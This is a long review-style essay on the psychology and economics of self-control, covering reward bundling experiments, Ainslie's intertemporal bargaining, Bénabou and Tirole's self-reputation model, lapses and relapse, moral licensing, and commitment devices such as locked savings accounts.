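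Stein and colleagues suggest that quit-smoking programmes might work better if they stressed the accumulating harm of smoking rather than the benefits of stopping. That is a reasonable idea to test, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone smoked less. The formula treats a delayed loss as a delayed gain with a minus sign, so it can't explain why bundling affected choices about losses more than choices about gains.

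An imposed bundle of real consequences would probably change behaviour outside the laboratory too. Examples include letting a worker only accept or refuse a full year of pension contributions, or selling someone lunches only by the month, in advance. In both cases somebody else has set the options. But a smoker is free to smoke this cigarette and refuse the next, and Stein and Madden acknowledge that clinicians cannot control when the benefits of good health arrive. Evidence from imposed bundles therefore shows how people value a series when they have to take all of it, but not whether they can treat a series that way when they don't have to.

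### When every choice stays open

Kirby and Guastello tested this in 2001. They offered people a series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, one choice applied to the whole series. In the second, participants could choose again each time, and expected the experimenters to contact them on each date for their choice. The third was the same as the second, except that the instructions called the present choice "the best indication of how you will choose every time".

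This suggestion made people significantly more likely to choose the larger, later reward when the rewards were food. Stein and Madden note that the effect did not reach significance for money.

In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, a 2018 working paper, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues point out that the suggestion in Kirby and Guastello's instructions stated the hypothesis under test as a fact, so participants may have chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. They also object that the experimenters never contacted participants for the later choices. In *Regulation of Choice Behavior*, a doctoral thesis on the experiment that the working paper describes, Schuhr objects that Kirby and Guastello told people something that nobody had established and that is probably not a fact, though he does not accuse them of deliberate deception.

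Telling people that today's choice predicts later ones could change what they choose even if it is inaccurate, as a parent's warning may. This objection matters because an experimenter's instruction is a poor substitute for a belief that people form about themselves. Someone deciding at home whether to have a drink has no experimenter to please by refusing it.

In *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling* (2011), Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions by having people make the later choices. Thirty regular smokers and thirty non-smokers, all undergraduates at the University of Cape Town, chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later, on four occasions two weeks apart. Some chose independently each time. Others were told at the start to consider each decision as part of a series. For the rest, the first choice settled all four.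 Everyone received the amounts they had chosen.

Smokers chose the larger sums more often when the experimenters suggested or imposed a bundle, and the preference grew with experience. Non-smokers showed neither effect. Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected the non-smokers' result, on the theory that people who aren't prone to addiction already tend to see such decisions as part of a series and so gain less from a reminder.

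The theory is plausible, but this result is only weak evidence for it. If each set of thirty was divided equally, only ten smokers received the suggestion. Although the effect was significant in smokers and not in non-smokers, the difference between the two groups may not be significant. The offers also depended on participants' earlier answers, which, as Ainslie and colleagues object, can give people a reason to misstate their preferences to get better offers later.

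Ainslie and colleagues designed an experiment to meet these objections. They recruited 230 students at Georgia State University and told none of them that one choice predicts another. Each student made 70 choices between a sum paid that day, from $10 to $300, and a larger sum paid 28 days later, or between similar pairs of delayed sums. The experimenters picked one decision at random for payment. If the amounts were $100 or more, payment also depended on a one-in-ten draw.

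In the control sessions, each decision covered a single pair of payments, and the sooner one came that day, the next day or 35 days later. In the other sessions, each decision covered a series of two or three pairs, spaced 35 days apart. Some students had to choose the same way throughout a series. Others could choose freely in each pair, so they could follow the plan a present-biased person should like best, taking the smaller sum today and the larger sum in every later pair.

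In the control sessions, students tended to choose the larger sum more often when both payments were further away. Students who saw the pairs side by side were free to treat them differently, but chose almost the same way in the later pairs as in the first. The economists estimated that exponential discounting described about 30% of choices better than hyperbolic discounting did for single pairs, and 74% for series. Series of three had a larger effect than series of two.

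The paper claims this as the first properly controlled evidence of bundling in people. The choices did become more consistent. In theory, bundling should also make people more patient, but the estimated discount rates rose, though not significantly. A student who takes the smaller sum in all three pairs is as consistent as one who takes the larger sum in all three. Students could also have chosen consistently because they wanted to give matching answers, or because it was convenient to click on the same side of the screen.

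The students also made all their choices in one sitting. Anyone who chose the larger sum for the third pair would get it without having to resist the smaller one two months later. The "free" series let students choose separately for each pair, but they couldn't wait to make each choice when its time came. It therefore could not show whether today's choice affects what people expect of themselves later. The Cape Town experiment used small groups, but in this respect it was closer to the problem.

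Money was also an awkward choice because participants showed little present bias for it. The average β in the control sessions was 0.97, close to the average for money in Imai and colleagues' collection. A person with so little present bias has few reversals for bundling to prevent. There would have been more to prevent among smokers, or among the Berkeley participants who had to transcribe Greek letters.

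Scholten and colleagues reviewed experiments published up to April 2017 and found four on bundling that measured how people discount money. Discounting fell in three of the four. This is encouraging, but a few small experiments could easily produce the same result if researchers were less likely to publish failures. There is fairly good evidence that people are more patient when a series of choices is imposed on them than when they make a single choice, at least when the money is hypothetical. It is much less certain whether people bundle choices on their own and resist things they would otherwise give in to.

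### Seeing choices together without discounting

Considering choices together can also help someone who doesn't discount hyperbolically. *Choice Bracketing*, a 1999 paper by Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Matthew Rabin, distinguishes narrow bracketing, in which a person makes each choice by itself, from broad bracketing, in which they consider the combined consequences of a set of choices. Bundling is a form of broad bracketing, but broad bracketing doesn't require the person to choose the same option every time.

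The best-known example of the difference involves risk rather than waiting. The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Suppose that a person weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as gains. One bet is then worth half of 200 minus half of 250, or −25, so the person refuses it. Two bets together give a one in four chance of winning $400, a one in two chance of winning $100 and a one in four chance of losing $200. With the loss weighted in the same way, the pair is worth 100 + 50 − 125, or +25.

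Someone who refuses every bet when considering them one at a time accepts them all when considering them in pairs. Over a hundred bets, the chance of losing money overall is less than one in a thousand. The choice changes because losses on some bets cancel against gains on others before the person evaluates them. The person is no more patient than before and feels the same way about losses.

The same thing can happen with small choices that add up. A meliorator who saw the totals for A and B side by side would pick B. The saver who can't see why £430 in thirty years should matter might care about the £82,000 or so that £100 a month would become at 5% a year. A perfectly patient person could make either mistake, so if bundling changes someone's choices, that doesn't prove they discount hyperbolically. The experiments with identical pairs of rewards are better evidence on that point, provided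 people understood their options.

Broad bracketing can also lead to worse choices. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson that Read, Loewenstein and Rabin discuss, students chose snacks for three weekly classes. Those who chose each snack on the day tended to stay with their favourite, while those who chose all three in advance picked much more variety. Three identical snacks look monotonous when chosen together, but eating the same snack once a week isn't, so a student who planned for variety could end up with a snack they didn't much like.

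An all-or-nothing bundle is worse still when the occasions differ. Suppose one of the five evenings is a reunion, where a drink is worth 12 instead of 5. If everything is counted at its value when it arrives, five drinks are worth 32, five clear mornings are worth 40, and four clear mornings plus a drink at the reunion are worth 44. A person who has to choose the same thing every evening does better with the mornings than with the drinks, but gets 4 less than they would by drinking only at the reunion.

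Flexibility also has a drawback for someone who postpones things. Read, Loewenstein and Rabin accept that narrow brackets can sometimes help self-control, because a daily target leaves less room for delay than a yearly one. A writer who has promised 700 pages a year can skip tonight and tomorrow and still believe they will keep the promise, but if they have promised two pages a day, they know by midnight whether they have kept it.

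## Personal rules: how today's choice comes to stand for later ones

A writer who has promised two pages a day can go to bed without writing them, and a household that keeps its rent and spending money in separate envelopes can open the wrong one. Yet people seem to rely on such rules. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites a survey of an American pension provider's customers in which 37% had set themselves a detailed spending budget. Of those, 45% said their spending would rise a great deal without it. A self-imposed bundle works only if something keeps people from having the drink tonight and starting the rule tomorrow.

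### Each choice as a test case

Ainslie thinks people resist temptation because of what they predict about themselves. Someone who has often changed their mind at the bar can't rely on an intention they formed at lunch. Their best evidence about what they will do tomorrow evening is what they do this evening, when the temptation is much the same. If they drink tonight, they will expect to drink on later evenings too, and will lose some of their hope of clear mornings. They value that hope now, and the prospect of losing it can outweigh the drink.

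The prediction then helps to make itself true. A person who still expects to keep the rule tomorrow can protect that expectation by refusing a drink today. Without it, they compare one drink with one clear morning and take the drink. Ainslie calls this process intertemporal bargaining, because the person has to reconcile what they want now with what they will want at other times.

People need not put the rule into words. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) suggests that they may think of what is at stake as their self-esteem, their good character or the approval of a dead relative.

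In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso use a thought experiment to isolate the role of the prediction. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells the smoker that, whatever they do now, they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel says instead that they will never smoke again after today, this cigarette seems harmless. The smoker has a reason to refuse only if their later smoking is still in doubt.

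### What a breach has to cost

The drink example shows how much the prediction has to change. Tonight the drink is worth 1 more than the clear morning. On the next four evenings, valued from tonight, the mornings are together worth 1.18 more than the drinks. The person should therefore keep the rule if

(chance of keeping it later after refusing − chance of keeping it later after drinking) × 1.18 > 1

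The difference between the two chances has to be about 85 percentage points. Someone who expects to keep the rule on 95% of later evenings if they refuse the drink would have to expect to keep it on no more than about 10% if they accept. It is hard to believe that one drink could lower the chance that much. In the angel's two cases the difference is zero, so only the drink's advantage of 1 is left.

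Looking further ahead makes the rule much easier to keep. Over ten evenings, the nine later mornings are worth 2.51 more than the nine drinks, so a difference of about 40 points is enough. Over a hundred evenings, about 12 points is enough. Quasi-hyperbolic discounters also need a smaller difference. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, they need 17 points over five evenings. With β at the Berkeley average of 0.89 and a clear morning worth 5.5, they need only 6.

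Whether a sensible person's expectation would fall that far depends on how they interpret the breach. Suppose they just count how often they have refused. A standard way to estimate a chance from a short record is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divide the first total by the second. With no earlier record, a person who refuses tonight puts their chance of refusing in future at two in three, and a person who drinks puts it at one in three. That difference of 33 percentage points is enough for someone who looks thirteen evenings ahead, counting tonight.

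After ten evenings without a drink, refusing again gives an estimate of 12 in 13 and drinking gives 11 in 13. The difference is now only 8 percentage points, too little even over a hundred evenings. If each evening counted only as one more entry in a record, a rule would weaken the longer a person kept it. The recovering alcoholic in Ainslie's account thinks a single drink would put their whole sobriety in doubt, so they must be treating that drink as much stronger evidence than one more entry.

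### A prisoner's dilemma without revenge

Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The drinker's options over five evenings have the same structure when valued from tonight:

| | Clear mornings after the next four evenings | Drinks on the next four evenings |
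|---|---|---|
| Refuses tonight | 11.60 | 10.42 |
| Drinks tonight | 12.60 | 11.42 |

Drinking tonight adds 1 whatever happens later. But refusing every time is better than drinking every time, and the person will face the same kind of table on each later evening.

Later selves can't punish tonight's self for drinking the way two people in a repeated game can punish each other for defecting. By tomorrow, tonight's self will have had the drink, and no later self can take it away or would gain anything by trying. Ainslie therefore changes the game so that it doesn't depend on retaliation. If tonight's self drinks, later selves abandon the rule only because keeping it no longer seems worthwhile. Tonight's self cares somewhat about later mornings, so expecting this is an immediate loss, and it has the same effect on tonight's choice as a threat.

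The problem with this threat is that tomorrow's self would do better to call tonight an exception and go back to the rule than to give up on all the later mornings. If the person foresees this tonight, a drink seems to put nothing at risk. Bénabou and Tirole raise this problem with models in which people know their own willpower and play a repeated game with themselves. Such models also allow infinitely many outcomes, from perfect abstinence to constant drinking, each supported by the expectation that it will continue. Ainslie accepts that his account can't predict a unique choice from a person's earlier incentives. Bénabou and Tirole wanted breaking the rule to have a consequence that a person couldn't cancel by deciding to start again.

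### Learning about one's own willpower

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people don't know how strong their will is. They find out during a craving, but afterwards they can't remember how badly they wanted to give in. Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which people recalled pain, hunger and craving poorly once these had passed. In the model, people remember what they did at least some of the time, so they judge their own willpower by their behaviour, much as they would judge someone else's.

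A version with invented numbers covers two evenings. Each evening, the person first decides whether to try to stay sober. Not trying is worth 9. If they try, they face a craving later that evening. Giving in leaves them with a total of 11, and holding out leaves them with 13, which is 16 minus 3 for the discomfort. Even a failed attempt is therefore better than not trying.

Present bias affects the person at both points. When they decide whether to try, the immediate pleasure of not trying counts as 12 instead of 9. During the craving, the discomfort of 3 counts as 4 if they have a strong will and as 6 if they have a weak one.

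Holding out brings 5 more in later benefits than giving in does. On the second evening, with nothing further at stake, a strong-willed person therefore holds out and a weak-willed person gives in. If p is the chance that the person thinks they have of being strong-willed, trying that evening is worth

13 × p + 11 × (1 − p)

This is at least 12, the value of not trying, only if p is at least one half.

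Now consider a weak-willed person who began the first evening believing they had a 60% chance of being strong-willed. In the middle of the craving, the discomfort of holding out is 6 and the benefit is 5, so it isn't worth it for tonight alone. But if they give in, tomorrow they will remember it, conclude that they are weak-willed and not try. Tomorrow will then be worth 9 instead of 11. Avoiding that loss of 2 outweighs tonight's shortfall of 1, so they hold out. Deciding to make a fresh start after a lapse would not help, because they would still know that they were weak-willed.

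This works only if people forget their feelings but remember their actions. If they could recall tomorrow how weak their will had been tonight, they would gain nothing by hiding it. They would also give in if they forgot their lapses more than half the time, because they would then expect to lose less than 1 by doing so.

Keeping records can therefore help, and Bénabou and Tirole point out that people don't have to write down their lapses. If a person records every success, a blank page is enough to reveal a lapse, as long as making a convincing false entry takes too much effort. They also cite evidence that shoppers remember their spending better when their payment method makes them write down the amount.

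People's confidence in their willpower affects their choices even when their actual willpower stays the same. Suppose a person starts out only 40% confident that they are strong-willed. If weak-willed people always held out, a successful evening would leave that confidence at 40%, too low for the person to try again. In the model's solution, a weak-willed person who remembers every lapse holds out on the first evening with a probability of two in three. A success then raises the person's confidence to 50%, just enough to make them willing to try the next evening. If they had started at 60%, the same weak-willed person would always hold out on the first evening.

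### When a rule becomes too strict

The same concern for one's reputation with oneself can produce too much restraint. Suppose that on one evening in five, perhaps because of a friend's wedding, holding out means giving up 6 instead of 3. It still brings only 5, so even someone planning calmly in advance would choose the drink. With such evenings included, trying is worth 12.6 on average to a strong-willed person, and people must be at least 62.5% confident that they are strong-willed to be willing to try.

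A strong-willed person who starts out 70% sure that their will is strong can drink at the wedding. Anyone might have done so, so they learn nothing about themselves from the drink and are still confident enough to try the next day. An equally strong-willed person who starts at 40% will not try the next day unless they get good news about themselves tonight. They can get it by refusing the drink, because no weak-willed person would put up with that much discomfort. In the middle of the craving, the discomfort of 6 counts as 8 to them, which is 3 more than the benefit of refusing. But giving in would make the next day worth 9 instead of 12.6, a loss of 3.6. So they refuse, which leaves them 1 worse off that evening. The more confident person avoids that loss and still tries the next day.

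Bénabou and Tirole use this result to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the model, such people are still present-biased but fear what one indulgence would reveal about them, so they may seem to an observer to care too much about the future. This is only a suggestion about anorexia, since the model contains nothing specific to the illness.

The confident wedding guest can make an exception only if they will later remember that the evening was unusual. In the model, a flexible rule fails if people can't later tell a real exception from an excuse. Weak-willed people then give in more often, and strong-willed people become more rigid.

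### Why clear lines work better than vague ones

A person deciding whether to drink may be unsure whether their rule forbids it tonight. Suppose a clear breach would lower their expected chance of keeping the rule on later evenings by 50 percentage points, and that, looking ten evenings ahead, they refuse a drink only if the fall is at least 40 points. Under the rule "no drinks from Monday to Thursday", a drink on Tuesday is clearly a breach, so they refuse. Under "drink only when there's a good reason", they may think there is an even chance that tonight's reason is good enough. The expected fall is then only 25 points, so they drink.

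A person tempted to make an exception also has to consider which other exceptions would be equally justified. In Ainslie's example, an alcoholic reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve would not affect the rest of the year. But the same reasoning could also allow a drink on their birthday, other people's birthdays and Saturdays. "No drinks at all" is easier to defend because the difference between none and some is obvious. Dieters and spenders have no such line, since everyone has to eat and spend money, and no one budget stands out from the others.

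Ainslie supports this with success rates. By the figures he cites, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop drinking, but only about 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off for long. These figures fit his account but are weak evidence for it, because dieters also contend with hunger, and lasting weight loss is a different kind of success from not smoking.

Studies of smokers who have to abstain at certain times are more useful. Ainslie cites research by Reuven Dar and colleagues on Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke during flights. Both groups had no urge to smoke at those times but strong urges at others. When smoking is out of the question, a person may stop considering whether to smoke. But the flight attendants were obeying an employer's rule, so their case shows the effect of being certain that one won't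 smoke. It doesn't show that a person can create that certainty alone.

A clear rule isn't always the best one. A rule against all drinking is easy to check, but it also forbids a drink at a reunion that would be worth a bad morning. "No drinks except at reunions" would be better, if reunions are rare and the person doesn't get to decide what counts as one.

### Can a prediction be a reason?

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected to Ainslie's account, arguing that a person has no reason to make a choice merely because it predicts later ones. If refusing a drink tonight is only a sign of clear-headed mornings to come, refusing it to get that sign seems to confuse evidence with causes.

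People sometimes mistakenly go to some trouble to get a favourable sign, even when getting it won't improve the thing it indicates. In an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, some people learned that being able to keep a hand in very cold water was a sign of a good heart condition, and others learned that it was a sign of a bad one. The first group kept their hands in for longer and the second group took them out sooner, although neither could improve their hearts by doing so.

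Ainslie answers that a drink tonight affects an alcoholic's later drinking as well as revealing something about it. An alcoholic's confidence in their future sobriety is part of what keeps them sober, and a drink damages that confidence because they remember it and draw a conclusion from it. Keeping a hand in cold water, by contrast, doesn't change the person's heart.

The angel's announcements don't settle this dispute because they fix the smoker's future, so smoking today can neither be evidence of later choices nor influence them. A better test would be a drink that the person is certain to forget, with no hangover or witness to remind them. Drinking it would still be evidence of a weak will, but it couldn't affect anyone's confidence tomorrow. The weak-willed person in Bénabou and Tirole's model would drink it. Bratman's objection would apply fully to someone who refused it only to avoid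 the bad sign, but not to someone who refuses an ordinary drink because they know they will remember it.

Today's choice could also affect later ones without any self-prediction. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, models a temptation that grows stronger each time a person gives in and weaker each time they resist. So someone who will face the choice again has an ordinary causal reason to resist. But if they foresee that they will resist tomorrow anyway, they may give in today. They can avoid this procrastination by adopting what Brown calls a prescriptive rule, a change in what they believe about their later choices. In the model, such rules stop working when the choices never end.

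### Keeping a plan without predicting anything

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defend versions of resolute choice, the view that a person can keep to a plan simply because it is the plan. A resolute person carries out a plan they had good reason to adopt, even when they would now prefer something else, as long as they have since learned nothing that would change it. They argue that people who can do this end up better off than people who decide afresh each time. In the drink example, even someone choosing tonight would rather have five clear mornings than five drinks.

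They would like one drink followed by four clear mornings even better. Resolute choice requires them to turn this down, and its critics doubt that having made a plan is enough reason to do so. Quinn's self-torturer faced the same difficulty after deciding to stop at setting 100 and then preferring 101.

Resolute choice and self-prediction differ on why someone would keep a rule on its last evening. Suppose someone gives up drinking for January and is offered a drink on the evening of the 31st. Refusing can no longer protect the rest of the month. If they refuse because of what drinking would predict about their later choices, those choices must come after January, such as next year's attempt or their other resolutions. A resolute person refuses for the same reason as on the 1st, which is that they resolved not to drink in January.

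Richard Holton writes about resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand later temptation. He thinks the skill lies in not reconsidering them. Ainslie classes this as a sophisticated form of suppression, in which a person learns which thoughts lead to giving in and turns away from them early. He objects that people sometimes reconsider with the drink in front of them and still refuse it. According to Ainslie, Bratman also used to advise against reconsidering, but later allowed it, with the fear of regret as a restraint.

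Holton's account describes a person who avoids reconsidering by changing the subject when someone mentions the bar, while Ainslie's describes one who thinks it through and says no. People do both, and the same person may do either on different evenings. But it is harder to avoid reconsidering when other people keep asking.

The psychologist Howard Rachlin held that people gain self-control by seeing single acts as parts of larger patterns. He compared such a pattern to a symphony, in which nobody would want to change single notes. The comparison works when one exception spoils the whole, as it might for someone who values never having missed a day. It works less well for someone who values clear mornings, because ninety-nine of them are almost as good as a hundred. Ainslie accepts that the pattern may be more rewarding, but he argues that knowing this does not remove the wish for the drink.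 He holds that, to resist, the person must also believe that tonight's drink would put the pattern at risk.

### What the commentators disputed

There has never been much direct evidence that people use self-prediction to control themselves. Ainslie (2001), in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, conceded that nobody had proved the existence of personal rules as he described them. Three years later, Bénabou and Tirole found no study that had directly examined whether people keep rules to protect their reputation with themselves. The closest evidence they could cite was Kirby and Guastello's experiment, in which a third of participants became more patient just from learning that the same choice would come up again.

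Ainslie describes one later attempt, by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Before each, they said how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. Before the first task, they also predicted how much they would revise these figures after it. They showed little awareness that what they did the first time would help predict what they did the second time. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not treat their intentions as resolutions. This objection is fair, but it leaves his account without a direct test in its favour.

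Ainslie's 2021 article distinguishes two kinds of willpower, resolve and suppression. Resolve means treating the present choice as a test case for later ones. Suppression means keeping one's attention off the temptation or dampening its appeal. He argues that suppression always takes effort, but that resolve becomes effortless once a person is confident of keeping it.

Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the distinction but argue that all resolve takes effort. They think that what Ainslie calls effortless resolve is a habit left behind by earlier resolve. The disagreement is partly about words, since Ainslie also thinks that resolve produces good habits. But he insists that such habits still depend on resolve, and proposes recognising them by the damage that lapses can do. A few unexcused lapses can destroy a habit of running every morning, whereas putting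 clothes on in an unusual order one day puts nothing at risk.

A more basic criticism is that Ainslie gives too much weight to discounting in explaining what willpower is for. Ross makes this case in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021). He argues that animals seldom face choices that differ only in when they get to consume something, and that people mostly have to deal with uncertainty, using methods of measuring risk that their culture has developed. In *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) notes that none of the 26 commentators appeared to deny that people discount hyperbolically. Ross's criticism is compatible with that, because hyperbolic discounting can be real and still explain only a small part of why people need rules. Bénabou and Tirole's model supports him to some extent, since it produces personal rules without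 a true hyperbola, although it does need some form of present bias.

Another commentary, *Willpower is overrated*, questions how well willpower works in daily life. In some studies, people who tried to resist temptations did reasonably well, but in others they succeeded less than half the time. These figures cover attempts to resist in general, so they don't show how often personal rules fail. But if someone gives in on most attempts, they will have little confidence left to lose, and Ainslie's account predicts that one more drink will seem to make hardly any difference.

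## When rules fail, and what outside commitments add

A personal rule works through what a person expects of themselves, so it fails when the choice they face no longer affects that expectation. Someone with a rule against drinking may decide that tonight doesn't count, or that last night's drink has left them nothing to protect. They may feel free to drink tonight because they are sure they will refuse tomorrow. People can also follow a rule too rigidly, obeying it for years after it has stopped doing them any good.

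### Exceptions are easy to find

Most people can think of many good reasons for an exception, and the reasons add up just as the drinks do. Suppose someone drinks only when they have a special reason, such as a birthday, an awful day at work or a visit from an old friend, and each reason comes up on one evening in ten. If they allow one such reason, they drink on 10% of evenings. If they allow seven that come up independently, they have a reason to drink on 52% of evenings, even though each reason is rare.

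People also judge their reasons for making an exception when the temptation is strongest. On Tuesday, someone would dismiss a colleague's leaving party as an excuse to drink, but by Friday evening, with a drink at hand, the party seems like a special occasion.

A little experimental evidence suggests that having a good reason to indulge weakens restraint. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists a 2016 experiment by Prinsen and colleagues in which people imagined breaking a diet, and imagining a good reason for it made them more willing to eat chocolate pie. Both the diet and the pie were hypothetical, so the result is about what people think they would do.

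### One lapse and then many

The psychologist Alan Marlatt, who studied relapse in drinkers and smokers, used the term "abstinence violation effect" for the collapse of a rule after a single breach. In his account, people who have sworn off something take one lapse as proof that they lack willpower. They feel guilty and see no point in abstaining any longer, so the lapse turns into a full relapse. Someone who blames the same lapse on an unusual situation is more likely to go back to abstaining.

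Ainslie's account leads to the same result. Looking ten evenings ahead, the person in the drink example keeps the rule only if drinking would lower their chance of keeping it later by at least about 40 percentage points. Suppose they expect to keep it on 90% of later evenings if they refuse tonight and on 30% if they drink. That 60-point difference is enough to make them refuse on most evenings, but one night a persistent host talks them into drinking. Their expectation is now 30%. The next evening, refusing might raise it to 50% and drinking might lower it to 20%, a difference of only 30 points, so they drink again.

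The belief that one drink ruins everything therefore makes the first drink less likely and the second more likely. Telling people that a lapse is no disaster should help them recover from one, but it also gives them less reason to avoid the first. The gentler message is better when most people will lapse anyway, as smokers who try to quit usually do.

In a 1975 experiment by Peter Herman and Deborah Mack, students who were watching their weight ate more ice cream if they had first drunk milkshakes, while other students ate less. This result fits Marlatt's account but may not hold outside the laboratory. In a 2009 study by Janet Tomiyama, Traci Mann and colleagues, women recorded what they ate in daily life, and those who were restricting their food did not overeat after breaking their diets.

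### Rules that outlive their purpose

A person who never breaks a rule can't find out whether they still need it. Someone who gave up alcohol at 25, after a bad year, might want no more than a glass with dinner by the time they are 45. But they can only be sure by drinking one, which they have spent twenty years treating as a disaster. Their record of success would look the same whether the rule was preventing a relapse or doing nothing. A former alcoholic may be wise not to test the rule, but a saver who still refuses every restaurant meal could test theirs for the price of one meal.

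Marketing researchers call excessive farsightedness hyperopia. According to *Repenting Hyperopia*, people tend to regret an indulgence soon afterwards, but regret at having resisted one grows over time, because they feel they missed out. Thinking about short-term regret led people to choose the virtuous option, and thinking about long-term regret led them to indulge. *Remedying Hyperopia* describes two field experiments, at a shopping mall and during Thanksgiving, in which people who anticipated long-term regret bought more pleasurable products and fewer practical ones, and spent more.

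These experiments show that people's choices depend on which regret they have in mind, but they don't show that the shoppers had been too strict before. After ten years, a person can easily forget a hangover but may still clearly remember missing a party. They also judge the party without having to go through the hangover.

A less strict rule might avoid some of this. Mead and Patrick proposed that people may consume less if they tell themselves "some other time" instead of "no, not ever". They reason that people infer what they want partly from their own behavior, so someone who keeps putting off a treat may conclude that they don't want it very much.

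### Planning to be good next week

People who expect to behave well next time, whatever they do now, have no reason to hold back today. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, tested whether this expectation makes people indulge more. In each experiment, one group made a single choice, and another made the same choice after learning that they would face it again. The repeat choice was a week later for films, magazines and snacks, and a month later for money.

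| Tempting option | Alternative | Chose the tempting option: single choice | Chose the tempting option: expecting to choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow film | Highbrow film | 57.5% | 80% |
| Lowbrow magazine | Highbrow magazine | 53% | 83% |
| Large cookie | Plain fat-free yogurt | 57% | 83% |
| Large cookie (second group of students) | Plain fat-free yogurt | 47.5% | 70% |
| 100 rupees now | 175 rupees in two weeks | 37% | 64.5% |

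In the experiment with money, the change came entirely from people who scored high on a test of self-control. Of these, 21% took the immediate sum when they had a single choice, but 64% did when they expected another chance. About two-thirds of the low scorers took the immediate sum in both cases.

People were also too optimistic about the next occasion. Asked which magazine they would want the following week, 67% predicted a highbrow one. In a similar group that made no prediction, only 36% chose one when the week came. In the first cookie experiment, students who expected to choose again anticipated less guilt about taking the cookie (3.2 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Expecting to choose between films later had no clear effect on students' guilt or choice of snack.

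This seems to contradict Kirby and Guastello, who found that people became more patient when they heard that today's choice was the best indication of later ones. Khan and Dhar ran a further experiment that largely reconciles the two findings. Of the students making a single choice, 47% took the cookie. Of those who knew only that they would choose again next week, 90% took it. But when the experimenters also told students that today's choice was the best indication of next week's, the figure fell to 53%.

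Students who were sure they would eat yogurt next week had no reason to think that a cookie today put that at risk. Hearing that today's choice predicted the next one gave other students a reason, but it only brought their rate of choosing the cookie back to about what it was for a single choice.

The Georgia State students, who could choose either payment in each pair, did not plan to be impatient now and patient later. They had to make the later choices right then, whereas Khan and Dhar's participants only had to imagine theirs and so could be more optimistic about them.

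One result does not fit a theory based only on prediction. Among students who learned that they would certainly get yogurt the following week, 90% took the cookie now, compared with 42.5% of those who learned that they would certainly get a cookie. The lower figure is about the same as for a single choice. Next week's snack was settled either way, so on Ainslie's account both groups should have chosen as if today were the only occasion. Khan and Dhar think the certain yogurt removed the guilt of taking the cookie. But a student who thinks a cookie once a fortnight is fine, and a cookie every week too many, might sensibly have taken the cookie now if yogurt was certain next week.

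That defence is weaker for the magazines, since the group expecting a second choice didn't compensate when it came. Over the two weeks, they chose the lowbrow magazine 68% of the time, against 47% for the others. The significance test counts two choices from each of 60 people as 120 independent choices, which makes the difference look more reliable than it is. In the second week alone, the difference was not significant.

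Most of these groups had only 30 to 40 people, and the effects were large, so bigger replications would be valuable. Related research on moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people readier to do something bad, gives reasons for caution. *When virtue leads to villainy*, a review, concludes that the effect is reliable but modest, and that just planning to do good can produce it. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations, with published studies showing larger effects than unpublished ones. An experiment would need about 165 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Later corrections for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.18 by one method and to about zero by another, and three attempts to repeat a well-known licensing experiment failed.

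### Handing enforcement to someone else

A commitment device is an arrangement a person makes in advance to remove a later option or make it less attractive. It doesn't depend on the person's predictions about their own behavior. A saver whose account is locked until June can't spend the money in March, no matter how good the excuse is or how often they have lapsed before.

People accept such arrangements more readily when they take effect later. In the four experiments of *Future Lock-In*, people were more likely to choose what they thought they should do, such as donating or improving themselves, when the choice would take effect in the distant future. Present bias predicts this effect, which is one reason to offer commitments well before they take effect.

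Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its current and former clients an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so its only special feature was the restriction. Of those offered the account, 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed preference reversals were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts.

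Also in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account where they deposited their own money for six months. They got the money back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine, and otherwise it went to charity. 11% of the smokers signed up. Smokers who received the offer, including those who refused it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. A surprise test at twelve months also showed an effect. If the offer did nothing for those who refused it, it raised the chance of passing by about 27 percentage points for those who accepted.

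Both experiments found benefits, but most people turned down the offer. Self-imposed deadlines have been more popular, though they have helped less. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2019), students at New York University alphabetized lists of 150 or 200 words. Some had a week to do one list for $20, and others had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Some students could set themselves earlier deadlines, and they would lose the payment for any list they finished after its deadline.

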